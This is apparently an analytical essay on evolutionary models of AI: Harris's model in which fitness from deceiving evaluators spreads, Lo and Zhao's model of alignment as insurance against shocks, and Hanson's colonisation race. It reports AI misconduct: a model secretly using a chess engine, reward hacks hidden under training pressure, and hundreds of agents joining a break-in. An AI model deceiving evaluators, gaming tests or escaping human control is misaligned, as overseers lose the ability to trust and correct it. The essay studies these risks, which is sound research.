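### A tree of programs

Random mutation is roughly reversible. If one mutation takes a lineage off a peak, a later one may take it back, and the population settles into a stable cloud around the peak. An AI system that redesigns itself makes deliberate changes, and its descendants may never return to the old design. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with a tree, along which programs can move in only one direction. The tree starts with a single program and branches from each program to the successors it might propose.

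If program $m$ is a possible successor of program $n$, its share of the computing power in the next generation is

$$x_m(t+1) = \frac{Q_{mn}\,f_n\,x_n(t)}{\bar f(t)}.$$

Here $x_n(t)$ is the parent's current share, $f_n$ is the parent's fitness, and $Q_{mn}$ is the fraction of the parent's successors that are program $m$. Dividing by the average fitness $\bar f(t)$ keeps the shares adding up to 1. Successors replace every program after one generation, but a program can propose an exact copy of itself. If all programs proposed only exact copies, the model would reduce to the replicator equation for separate generations.

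Harris makes no assumption about how good the programs are at design, which matters a great deal. Suppose two programs start with equal shares of the computing power. Program A has a fitness of 3 but designs badly, so all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times the size of B's. B's lineage passes it in the eighth generation and has more than 98% of the computing power by the thirtieth.

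### Lineage exponents

Harris measures this kind of long-run success with the lineage exponent. If one unit of program $n$ turns into $Z_n(s)$ units of descendants after $s$ generations, before any division by the average, then the lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

A lineage's exponent is the geometric mean of the factors by which it multiplies in each generation. Program A's exponent is 1 and program B's is 1.2. A's high fitness in the first generation gives its lineage a head start but doesn't affect its exponent. When two lineages have different exponents, the one with the higher exponent eventually grows exponentially relative to the other, so it overtakes the other despite any head start.

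Equal exponents don't guarantee that both lineages last. If one lineage has a constant fitness of 1 and another has fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, both have an exponent of 1, yet the second dies out. Some lineages have no exponent, such as one whose fitness alternates between 1 and 2 for periods that get longer so quickly that the running average never settles. Harris covers such cases with upper and lower limits, and shows that a lineage can come close to taking over, infinitely many times, without ever doing so, in which case the population has no end state to predict.

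A program's exponent can't exceed that of its ancestors, because all of its descendants are also theirs. Evolution in the model therefore works by elimination. In each generation, some programs lose the potential to match the best lineages, and their descendants eventually become a negligible share of the population.

In one of Harris's examples, every program has two successors, one fitter and one less fit. Fitness changes by 1/2 in the first generation and 1/4 in the second, and the change keeps halving after that. Starting from a fitness of 1, a lineage that always improves approaches 2. A lineage that gets worse in the first generation falls to 0.5 and can never rise above 1, because all the later changes add up to only 0.5. A lineage whose only mistake comes in the tenth generation also shrinks toward zero relative to the one that always improves, but its relative size takes about 700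 generations to halve.

Some experimental evidence suggests that present performance is a poor guide to a lineage's prospects. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that rewrite their own code. Earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, chose which agents to build on largely by the agents' own test scores. Those scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the best score among an agent's descendants. An estimate that pooled results from all of an agent's descendants correlated more strongly, at 0.51 to 0.87.

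Choosing parents by the pooled estimate produced an agent that solved 56.7% of 60 software tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference is two tasks, but the search took less than half the computing time. The best score among an agent's descendants isn't the same as a lineage exponent, and these searches were short. Still, the result supports Harris's decision to judge programs by their descendants.

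### When fitness rises

Average fitness in the model doesn't necessarily rise. Fisher's theorem guarantees an increase only when offspring match their parents, and these programs change their offspring on purpose. If every program designs successors that are 10% less fit than itself, average fitness falls by 10% per generation, and selection can't prevent this because there are no fitter successors to select.

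One safeguard is for each program to include itself among its proposed successors. Harris first considers a weak condition of this kind, called $\eta$-preservation, under which every program has at least a fixed chance $\eta$ of producing a successor no less fit than itself. The geometric mean of the population's fitness then can't stay below $\eta f^*$ in the long run, where $f^*$ is the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach or approach. This is because if we start from a program with fitness $f$ and follow only the successors at least as fit as their parents, that group alone multiplies by at least $\eta f$ per generation, and the whole population must grow at least as fast.

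If $\eta$ is 10%, this guarantees only a tenth of the best reachable fitness. The population's average fitness may also never settle. In another of Harris's examples, a main line of programs with a fitness of 1 produces side branches whose fitness alternates between 0 and a positive value. If that value and $\eta$ are both 0.5, the average ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.625 forever.

Harris's main theorem requires a stronger condition, $\eta$-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness converges to $f^*$, and almost all computing power goes to programs with fitness close to $f^*$.

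The proof compares growth rates. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.1, $f^*$ is 2, and the target is 1.9, slightly below $f^*$. Eventually some program exceeds the target and leaves locked copies, which then multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. Programs at or below the target multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs above it multiply by up to 2, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies, so the unlocked remainder multiplies by no more than 1.8. The locked copies above the target therefore outgrow everything else. The same argument works for any other target below 2.

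In the end state, then, locked copies have nearly all the computing power and have stopped designing anything new. The theorem also gives no timescale. If the best program starts with a millionth of the computing power and is 1% fitter than its rivals, it needs nearly 1,400 generations to reach half.

Convergence can fail if fitness has no upper bound. Suppose each leading program is so much fitter than the last that its successors vastly outnumber all earlier programs. Of those successors, 10% are locked copies, 5% are a still fitter program and 85% don't work. About 85% of the population then has a fitness of zero at any time, even though average fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that with locking and unbounded fitness, the average must reach arbitrarily high values, but leaves open whether it can repeatedly fall back to low values.

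Fitness in the model can be unbounded even though computing power is finite, because programs' shares depend only on how their fitnesses compare. This would happen if each new program could always attract ten times as much computing power as its predecessor when both were available, even if the total never grew.

Convergence to high fitness helps people only if fit programs are also useful. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs varies continuously with their fitness and stays within finite limits, then the population's expected usefulness converges to the average usefulness at fitness $f^*$. This result doesn't cover cases in which a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because even a one-in-a-million share of ten million running programs is ten programs.

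### Why deception spreads in the model

To study deception, Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts,

$$f = f_C + f_D,$$

where $f_C$ comes from real capability and $f_D$ comes from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. The two traits pass to successors independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and bounded fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values.

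This follows from the main theorem. Because the traits vary independently, the highest total fitness combines the highest $f_C$ with the highest $f_D$. Average total fitness converges to that sum, and neither part can exceed its own maximum, so the average of each part must converge to its maximum. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 1. A fully capable honest program has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable deceptive one has 11. If their lineages start with equal computing power and keep those fitnesses, the honest one has less than 1% of the combined total after fifty generations.

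So deception can win under human-directed selection, which is a difficulty for the view that such selection will keep AI docile. But under the theorem, selection maximises the fitness that programs gain from deception, not the amount of deception. If small exaggerations add more fitness than large lies, the population will settle on small exaggerations. If evaluators catch liars often enough that every deceptive strategy reduces fitness, the highest value of $f_D$ is zero, the value for honest programs, and the theorem predicts honesty.

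The assumption that the two traits are independent is also doubtful. Deceiving evaluators might take effort away from the task, in which case no program could have the maximum of both traits. If each unit of fitness gained from deception lowered capability by two units, selection would favour honesty. But a program that understands its evaluators well might be better at both helping and fooling them.

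Eicher's simulation of alignment tests produced a broadly similar result, although its models don't design their successors. In one version, a model's beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. On average, the deceptive beliefs scored as well on the test as the benign ones, and the neutral ones scored lower. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some beliefs from the other clusters also count as deceptive. But deceptive beliefs didn't need an advantage over benign ones to spread, because they could displace neutral ones.

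Nobody has measured $f_D$ for real AI systems across generations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A similar measurement for whole lineages would show whether deception raises or lowers fitness, and Harris's result depends on the answer.

### How plausible locking is

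Locking seems easy to arrange for software, since anyone with a program's files can copy them exactly. Some systems already do something similar. For example, the archive in Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine protects good agents from bad redesigns. But an archive only keeps old agents available. It doesn't guarantee them a constant rate of reproduction, and as it fills up, each old agent tends to face more competition to be the next parent.

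A locked copy must have constant fitness as well as constant code, and constant fitness is much harder to arrange. An exact copy of the best chatbot of 2023 would attract few users now, because users have better alternatives and expect more. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the main theorem describes a real market.

Even within a single experiment, an AI agent can survive unchanged and still lose its high score if the standard of evaluation changes. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents and the AI evaluators that score them evolve together. The system divides its search into periods. During each period, one evaluator stays fixed while possible replacements compete on a separate set of examples with known answers. If a replacement does better, it takes over, and the system erases every score that depended on the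 old evaluator, including those of agents from earlier periods.

On a set of software tasks, the best agent from this system solved 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Alex Iacob explains in University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that the quality of the test limits how far such an agent can improve. People who want continued progress therefore have a reason to replace a fixed test, although one with a maximum score suits Harris's theorem well because it makes fitness constant and bounded. Iacob and colleagues' mathematical guarantees treat each period between changes as a separate search with a fixed standard. Harris's theorem could be applied the same way, but it describes the limit of infinite time, and a few dozen generations between changes may be far too few.

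Harris also considers locking as something people might choose to build. If they could accurately measure how useful an AI system is, such a process could produce very useful systems. But if deception raises a system's measured usefulness, locking does harm, because it preserves the systems that deceive most successfully along with the most capable ones.

### What interactions between lineages would change

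Programs in the model don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other programs are doing, and lineages never exchange code. Harris acknowledges these simplifications, and the last one already doesn't hold for some AI systems. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, a system that combines improvements from different branches of its tree.

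Exchanging code between lineages would undermine the winnowing result in particular. In the example with shrinking steps, a lineage that made a mistake in the first generation could never recover, but it might if it could copy code from a better lineage. A program's exponent would then no longer limit what its descendants can achieve. Useful code could also outlive the lineage that produced it, and so could methods for deceiving evaluators. A developer who shut down one deceptive lineage might therefore find its methods in another.

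If a program's fitness depends on which other programs are running, the population may have no fixed maximum to approach. Suppose program A exploits B, B exploits C, and C exploits A. Whenever one becomes common, the program that exploits it gains an advantage, so the population may cycle indefinitely. No program is best in every situation, and locking in copies of any one wouldn't change that.

Interaction between AI systems could make deception less or more advantageous. Competing systems might expose one another's lies, particularly if people rewarded them for it. But systems might also help hide each other's lies, and copies of the same program would have an evolutionary reason to do so. The deception theorem leaves out both possibilities, so it is best read as a conditional prediction about programs that compete only through the computing power people give them.

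### Whether automated scoring would help

Harris suggests that people could weaken selection for deception by replacing human judgment with objective tests. If a program could gain computing power only by passing such tests, deceiving a human evaluator wouldn't help it. It could still gain by reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the test's designers intended. Harris accepts this but argues that reward hacking wouldn't specifically promote deceiving people.

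The two are hard to separate in practice. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of its chess ability against a strong chess program. In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess engine to choose its moves, winning 19 games and drawing one. It never disclosed the engine in its final output. An automated scorer that counted wins would have favoured this behaviour, and someone who relied on the final output would have overestimated the model's chess ability.

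Hoang argues that the instructions were ambiguous, since "your ability" might reasonably include the use of tools. When Hoang added a definition that called for the model's own reasoning, the model didn't use the engine in any of five attempts. That suggests clearer rules can help a lot, but five attempts are few. A model that still used the engine a third of the time would have about a 13% chance of avoiding it in all five.

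Training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning can also encourage concealment. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's October report on a small training run of this kind. In that run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Many tasks also have no objective test. Iacob and colleagues could check computer code by running it, but they calibrated their AI reviewers of scientific papers against human decisions to accept or reject them. If human reviewers reward confident writing or overlook certain errors, an AI reviewer trained to match them may do the same. The automated reviews would then still depend on human judgment, but less visibly.

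AI reviewers may have biases, such as favouring text written by AI. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewers were about equally strict with human and AI authors. A separate panel of AI judges then accepted 40.5% of the papers by AI writers that had evolved alongside the reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. Using a separate panel makes it less likely that the writers had merely learned to please one reviewer. But we can't tell from the AI judges' decisions how much of the gain came from better science and how much from more persuasive writing, which in Harris's terms is the difference between $f_C$ and $f_D$.

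Developers seem to be making progress against cheating. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is evidence against a steady rise in deception if the improvement extends to cheating that tests don't detect, but Harris's model would predict it if it comes partly from models hiding their cheating better. Developers could check by giving successive models tasks with hidden opportunities to cheat, without using the results to train models or to choose which ones to build on.

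## A model of humans and AI systems evolving together

In Harris's model, people hand out computing power but do not themselves change. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) let both humans and AI systems change. Lo and Zhao ask whether Butler was right to expect that machines would treat people kindly as long as the machines needed them.

Even if AI systems need people, selection favours helping them only if the helpful lineage gets a benefit that its rivals don't. Suppose one AI lineage uses resources to improve public health. A healthier population can build more data centres, but rival lineages can use those too, without having contributed. In Lo and Zhao's model, the helpful lineage's extra benefit is insurance against failures that hit all its copies at once.

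### Choice under shared risk

The model builds on earlier work by Lo and the legal scholar Thomas Brennan. Their 2012 paper, *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, describes animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. All the animals in a generation face the same weather, with a 75% chance of sun. If it is sunny, each valley nest produces three offspring and each plateau nest produces none. If it rains, the valley floods and the numbers are reversed.

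An animal that always picks the valley has 2.25 offspring on average, and one that picks it 75% of the time has 1.875. But population growth multiplies across generations. The mixed type, with three-quarters of its members in the valley, is multiplied by 2.25 in sun and 0.75 in rain. Over four typical generations, three sunny and one rainy, it grows by a factor of $2.25^3 \times 0.75$, or about 8.5. The always-valley type is multiplied by $3^3 \times 0 = 0$, so it dies out.

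Long-run growth therefore depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the factors. If a type picks the valley with probability $f$, its average log growth is

$$0.75\log(3f) + 0.25\log\big(3(1-f)\big),$$

which is highest at $f = 0.75$. In a simulation by Brennan and Lo, ten always-valley animals had 15.9 million descendants by the thirteenth generation, and then the first rain killed them all. The 75% type grew more slowly but numbered 174 million by generation 25. A type that picked the valley 90% of the time had reached only 7.2 million by then.

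Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces the biological idea to attempts to explain why annual plants leave some of their seeds ungerminated. If every seed sprouted in the same year, one drought could kill them all. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* points out that high average log growth doesn't guarantee survival. A lineage with few members can still die out by chance.

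The argument also depends on the risk being shared. If every nest had its own weather, about three-quarters of valley nests would succeed in every generation, and the type that always nests in the valley would outgrow the others. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out the intermediate cases for AI agents that choose between two actions, one of which succeeds 80% of the time. When all copies of an agent have the same luck, their lineage grows fastest if 80% of them choose that action. The best proportion rises to 88% if the copies share their luck in only half of generations, and to 97% if they share it in a tenth. Copies subject to the same platform's rules share a lot of luck, but copies that serve different users, who judge them separately, may share very little.

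### Alignment as insurance

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage, such as a model family, consists of instances that share a policy, and one generation is a cycle of training and deployment. In each generation, an instance either puts all its resources into replication or uses a fraction $c$ of them to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call providing the service "aligned" and putting everything into replication "self-directed". Both terms describe what an instance does, whatever its goals.

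In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves $m$ successors and an aligned one leaves $m(1-c)$. With probability $p$, a shock such as a failure of its shared weights or power supply hits the whole lineage. People then restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, and each restored instance leaves $h_H$ successors. If the lineage can also restore itself, every instance leaves another $h_A$ successors, whatever it did before the shock.

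If a share $f$ of its instances are aligned, the lineage grows by $m(1-cf)$ in a normal generation and by $(1-s)h_H + h_A + (2s-1)h_H f$ in a shock. More alignment lowers normal growth and raises growth after a shock. The share with the highest average log growth is

$$f^* = \underbrace{\frac{p}{c}}_{\text{hedge}} - \underbrace{\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1}}_{\text{leakage}} - \underbrace{\frac{(1-p)\,h_A/h_H}{2s-1}}_{\text{substitution}},$$

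or the nearest possible share if this comes out below 0 or above 1. The hedge term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the chance of a shock and falls with the cost of the service. Leakage reflects the help that people give to self-directed instances by mistake, and substitution reflects the lineage's ability to restore itself.

Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of a shock and the service uses 10% of an instance's resources. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the favoured share is $0.02/0.1$, or 20%. The lineage gives up 2% of its growth in normal generations, and in return people restore a fifth of it after each shock. A fully self-directed lineage would grow faster but die out at the first shock.

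If people judge correctly only 90% of the time, leakage reduces the favoured share by about 12 percentage points, to about 8%. If the lineage can also restore itself at 5% of human capacity, substitution reduces the share by another 6 points, to under 2%, and at 7% of human capacity the share falls to zero. Even without any self-restoration, the share is zero if people judge correctly less than about 85.5% of the time.

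Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the 20% also depends on what counts as a generation. If the service takes a tenth of an instance's resources regardless of the cycle's length, halving the cycle roughly halves the chance of a shock per cycle, and so halves the favoured share.

Selection towards these shares can be very weak. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a lineage that is 10% aligned grows only about 0.4% more slowly per generation than one at the favoured 20%. The better lineage would need about 177 generations, on average, to double in size relative to the other. Lo and Zhao assume an AI generation lasts three months to a year, so that is 44 to 177 years. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, they show for a simpler case that a lineage's loss of growth is roughly proportional to the square of its distance from the best mix, so small deviations slow growth very little.

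For the 0.4% to matter, a policy would have to be passed down nearly unchanged for all that time. But companies usually train each flagship model from scratch, and ordinary changes in training could easily outweigh such a small advantage. The penalty for complete self-direction is much larger, since the first shock is fatal. At 2% per generation, though, a shock comes only once every 12 to 50 years on average, and no family of large language models is even 12 years old yet.

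The insurance also requires copies of the same policy to make different choices. If all copies make the same choice in each generation, the lineage can't insure just a fifth of itself, and Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example without self-restoration, selection favours full alignment only if targeting accuracy exceeds about 99.4%. At 90% accuracy, identical choices reduce the favoured share from 8% to zero.

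Real copies seem to fall somewhere in between. When a test of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents led to the Hugging Face break-in, about 700 of them took part in the break-in, according to Brennan and colleagues. The agents coordinated through a shared message board, but they didn't all do the same thing.

People can also reward AI in ordinary times, which makes insurance much less important. If the reward is a fraction $B$ of an instance's normal yield, selection favours full alignment whenever $(2s-1)B \ge c$. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward worth 12.5% of normal yield is enough, however rare shocks are. Paying customers already reward useful AI this way, so the insurance argument seems to matter mainly for services that people need but don't pay for.

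### Growing autonomy

A lineage that can insure itself has less use for insurance from people. In the example with 90% accuracy, a lineage that devotes 1% of its resources to the service receives restoration worth 8% of human capacity. If putting the same 1% into its own repair systems would restore more than 8%, selection favours moving everything it devotes to the service into those systems. The favoured aligned share then drops abruptly to zero.

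A growing AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can provide only a fixed amount of restoration after a shock, each AI instance gets less of it as the population grows, while its self-restoration stays the same. In the example with self-restoration at 5% of human capacity, the favoured aligned share reaches zero once the AI population has grown by about 27%. If fully self-directed AI can keep growing without human help, the loss is permanent.

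This result depends on what restoration involves. Replacement chips are scarce, but one software patch can repair every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao treat restoration as scarce for this result, but as something like a patch when they study the two populations together.

### Whether people would keep targeting

Finding out which AI systems have been helping takes effort. Lo and Zhao imagine two types of people, those who check before restoring an AI and those who restore at random. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, the people who check leave fewer descendants because they spend effort that the others don't. Checking then dies out, and selection no longer favours alignment.

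Checking can survive only if the people who do it get enough extra benefit and enough of them do it at the start. In the example without self-restoration, more than 71% of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any alignment. Below that level, the people who check gain nothing from it.

The worry about free riding is reasonable, since it is a familiar problem. But the model relies on natural selection among humans, which takes many generations of 25 to 30 years each, and people can start or stop paying for a public good much faster than that. For example, governments fund food inspection through taxes, so restaurant customers don't have to test their own food. A government could pay for AI evaluation in the same way. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change their result.

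### How much alignment people need

Selection may favour some alignment but too little for people to survive. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

$$\gamma_H + \Lambda\,\big[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-\big].$$

Here $\gamma_H$ is the growth rate without AI, $\beta_+$ is the benefit of aligned activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm from self-directed activity. AI's influence on people, $\Lambda$, increases with the number of AI instances per person.

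Suppose that this influence can increase without limit and that AI can outgrow people without their help. The human population then dies out if the aligned share stays below

$$\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

If aligned activity helps people as much as self-directed activity hurts them, half of AI activity has to be aligned, but insurance alone supports at most 20% in the example. For 20% to be enough, the benefit would have to be more than four times as strong as the harm.

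The prediction of extinction depends heavily on the equation for human growth, in which Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people and that the harm increases with AI's numbers. If self-directed AI were harmless, or if AI's influence levelled off early enough, the human population would keep growing even with no alignment at all. The equation also doesn't limit human numbers, so successful coexistence in this part of the model means that both populations grow forever. Neither the formula for the favoured aligned share nor the results about autonomy depend on these assumptions.

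Lo and Zhao's simulations include a feedback in which a larger human population can restore more AI, which raises the favoured aligned share. Two runs had the same parameters and starting point and differed only in their shocks. In one, five shocks during the first human generation slowed AI's growth, which gave the human population time to expand, and the aligned share passed the 32% that people needed. In the other, there was only one shock to AI, which grew faster, and the human population declined towards zero. People reached safety within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks, so even someone who knew every parameter couldn't have predicted the end state from this starting point.

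These runs assume that AI adjusts to its favoured share immediately. When Lo and Zhao simulated the adjustment, using different parameters, AI typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to that share. This is longer than the ten generations in which people either reached safety or failed to. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that such delays could change the outcome.

The model predicts better outcomes for people when AI can't restore itself, because such AI can't drive the human population to zero. In one simulation, the aligned share was only 20%, too low to keep the human population from falling. With fewer people to restore it, AI collapsed under repeated shocks. The human population then recovered, and AI eventually did too. AI's dependence on people protected them here, much as Butler hoped, though not through kindness.

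### When restrictions end

At present, people can also influence AI more directly, by refusing to deploy or fund systems that don't help them. In the model, such restrictions favour alignment if a self-directed system loses more from them than it would from serving people. But evaluators make mistakes, so an aligned system always risks an undeserved penalty. Very heavy penalties can therefore favour systems that merely look aligned or that spread outside human control.

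People might also lose the ability to impose restrictions, for a reason that mirrors the insurance argument. As AI failures become rarer, selection less strongly favours people who keep the skills to manage without AI.

Even if restrictions produce alignment, it may not last once they are lifted. If people then restore AI indiscriminately and offer no other rewards, and the service makes a fully aligned lineage shrink by 5% relative to a self-directed one in every normal generation, its relative size falls to about 8% of what it was after 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

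If people keep targeting their help, alignment declines more slowly. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases with 50 AI generations per human generation. During the first human generation after the restrictions ended, AI was still at least 87% aligned on average, although selection was moving it towards 20%, 38% or 48%. Good behaviour across a population of AI systems could therefore mislead observers, because it may only reflect people's past selection for it.

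### What has been measured, and what would test the model

Researchers have measured almost none of the model's parameters. Lo and Zhao base the number of AI generations per human generation, 25 to 120, on the typical lengths of each. They say no suitable record of past failures exists for estimating the chance of a shock. Self-restoration is hard even to define. For instance, many computing services restart failed programs automatically, but people built those services and keep them running.

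Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters to find out how much the unknown values matter. The chance of a shock ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the cost of the service from 2% to 50%, and the aligned share that people need from 10% to 90%. They assumed no self-restoration and no rewards in ordinary times. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations and as much as people need in 2.4%.

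More favourable ranges for shocks, targeting, cost and the required share together raised the 2.4% to 99.7%. With the original ranges, rewards worth 20% of normal yield raised the 2.4% to 36.4%, but self-restoration at a tenth of human capacity eliminated alignment in 95% of combinations. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so the 2.4% is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

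Some experimental evidence supports the older model of choice under shared risk. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, had 82 people guess 200 times which of two film stars would appear on a screen. One star appeared 70% of the time. The model predicts that people will mix their guesses if a wrong guess pays nothing, but will always pick the more common star if a wrong guess pays half as much as a right one. The participants did mix more when wrong guesses paid nothing. But they weren't facing a shared risk, so mixing only lost them money. Lo and colleagues explain the mixing as a habit that evolved when people's ancestors faced shared risks, but a guessing game can't confirm that explanation.

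For AI, the closest evidence comes from small neural networks and is mixed. Brennan and colleagues trained some networks to predict which of two actions the environment would reward. When these networks kept training on their whole history, they came close to the mix of actions that is best for a lineage. Other networks learned by reinforcement, repeating actions that had been rewarded. They moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so training may work against the hedging that selection would favour. Brennan and colleagues say the link between their theory and real AI systems has not yet been established.

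Biologists have a demanding standard for claims about bet-hedging. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, a study of fruit flies that differ in their attraction to light, uses a list of six increasingly convincing kinds of evidence. The first is a description of a possible bet-hedging trait, and the last is a match between the observed variation and the predicted optimum. The study provides the first three kinds, whereas Lo and Zhao's claim about AI has only the first.

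Researchers could test the insurance mechanism in a laboratory by taking a population of AI agents like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment, adding failures that hit whole lineages, and restoring agents according to their past service. The model predicts that aligned behaviour will become more common as failures become more frequent or targeting more accurate, and less common as agents acquire their own backups. If failures hit agents one at a time, mixed lineages should lose their advantage. It would count against the model if fully self-directed lineages did just as well through repeated shared failures, or if better backups made no difference.

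Records of real outages would also help, because they could show whether people first restore the systems that helped them most or the ones that earn the most money. If past service makes no difference to that choice, helping people does not insure an AI system against outages, and any alignment that AI systems show must have another cause.

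## Arguments about the far future

The models of Harris and of Lo and Zhao start from AI systems much like today's. Other writers have tried to look thousands or millions of years ahead, though nobody can guess what technology and politics will be like then. They think competition still makes some forecasts possible, because ways of living that compete badly should eventually disappear.

### The race for the stars

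The economist Robin Hanson (1998) applied this reasoning to space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, colonists send out probes, which he calls seeds. The first seed to reach a star system claims it and builds a colony, which launches more seeds. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the colonies have different values and act independently.

Let $R$ be the resources a colony has gathered when it launches, $C$ the cost of a seed, and $A$ the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. At the very edge of settled space, where every system ahead is free, each colony founds on average

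$$G = \frac{R}{C\,A}$$

new colonies. Suppose a colony can afford 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so that $G$ is 2. Some of its descendants could fly faster, lose twice as many seeds, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead of the others and become the new frontier. The frontier keeps speeding up like this until $G$ falls to 1, when only one of all the seeds that a colony launches survives to found another.

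Hanson argues that if the first colonists vary enough, lineages that devote almost all their resources to spreading will eventually occupy the frontier, whatever the first colonists want. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Hanson compared his model with astronomical observations. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light, so nobody seems to be using much of it. A past wave of colonists could have left the light unused if they were in a hurry and large structures took too long to build. But Hanson accepts that the observation would also be unsurprising if civilisations that colonise space are extremely rare. His model also predicts a wall of activity at the current frontier, some distance away, and a local shortage of resources that support rapid growth. When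 he wrote, astronomers had neither found nor ruled out either.

The claim that frontiers select for speed has better evidence on Earth. Cane toads at the front of their spread across Australia have longer legs and travel faster than toads in areas the species reached long ago. Colonists, unlike toads, might agree to slow down. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, makes this the main exception to his forecast. A strong central government could set whatever pace it chose if it kept all colonists alike for a million years. It would have to establish control early, while the home system is still growing quickly and can send richer, more advanced expeditions to overtake any rebels. Once growth slows, the rebels are out of reach. Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

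The forecast also requires many generations of colonists. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas long-range settlement takes only a few. Suppose a fast-spreading lineage starts as one colonist in a billion and gains 5% on the others per generation, as in an ordinary mixed population. It needs 425 generations to become the majority. If each hop is ten light-years, that happens within 4,250 light-years, well inside our galaxy. But if each hop is 100 million light-years, a journey of 10 billion light-years takes only 100 generations, and the lineage still makes up about one colonist in eight million at the end. Hanson's 2008 essay rules out such hops by assuming that no seed can travel even a million light-years quickly and reliably, but no probe yet built could test this.

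### Patient expansion

Colonists could also race to the frontier as a means to another goal. Suppose one civilisation wants only to spread, while another wants to create happy lives but knows that it must claim star systems before it can fill them. The second can do everything the first does until no unclaimed systems remain within reach, then use the systems it holds to create happy lives. Its probes need instructions for this, but these add little to what a probe must carry anyway. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces this kind of argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and credits Paul Christiano with elaborating it in 2013.

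Even a measurable handicap might not matter, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach and so limits how far competing civilisations can spread. If the extra instructions slowed a civilisation's probes by one part in a million, then over a journey of 10 billion light-years the probes would fall 10,000 light-years behind, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy. If reachable space were infinite, the same handicap would eventually leave the civilisation with almost nothing.

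The second civilisation has to burn resources as wastefully as its rival during the race and still have something left that it can defend afterwards. Hanson's 2008 essay is fairly encouraging about this because he assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. Colonists who stopped racing and settled could then hold their systems indefinitely, and a lineage could leave a few of them behind without losing much speed. The regions behind the frontier would be full of life instead of burnt out, and what their inhabitants valued would depend on choices that selection had barely influenced. Hanson's approach therefore allows two opposite outcomes, depending on whether frontier colonists leave anyone behind.

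Patience is a harder problem, because an agent that cared 0.01% less about each successive year would give events a million years away a weight of about $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero. Assadi is unsure whether people would give up consumption now for benefits so far off. Selection might help, though, because in Hanson's 1998 model it favours colonists with unlimited patience about investments that keep pace with the frontier. The reply depends most on whether a civilisation's values can survive billions of years in which it behaves as if it didn't have them, and human history is far too short to test this.

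### Bostrom's two scenarios

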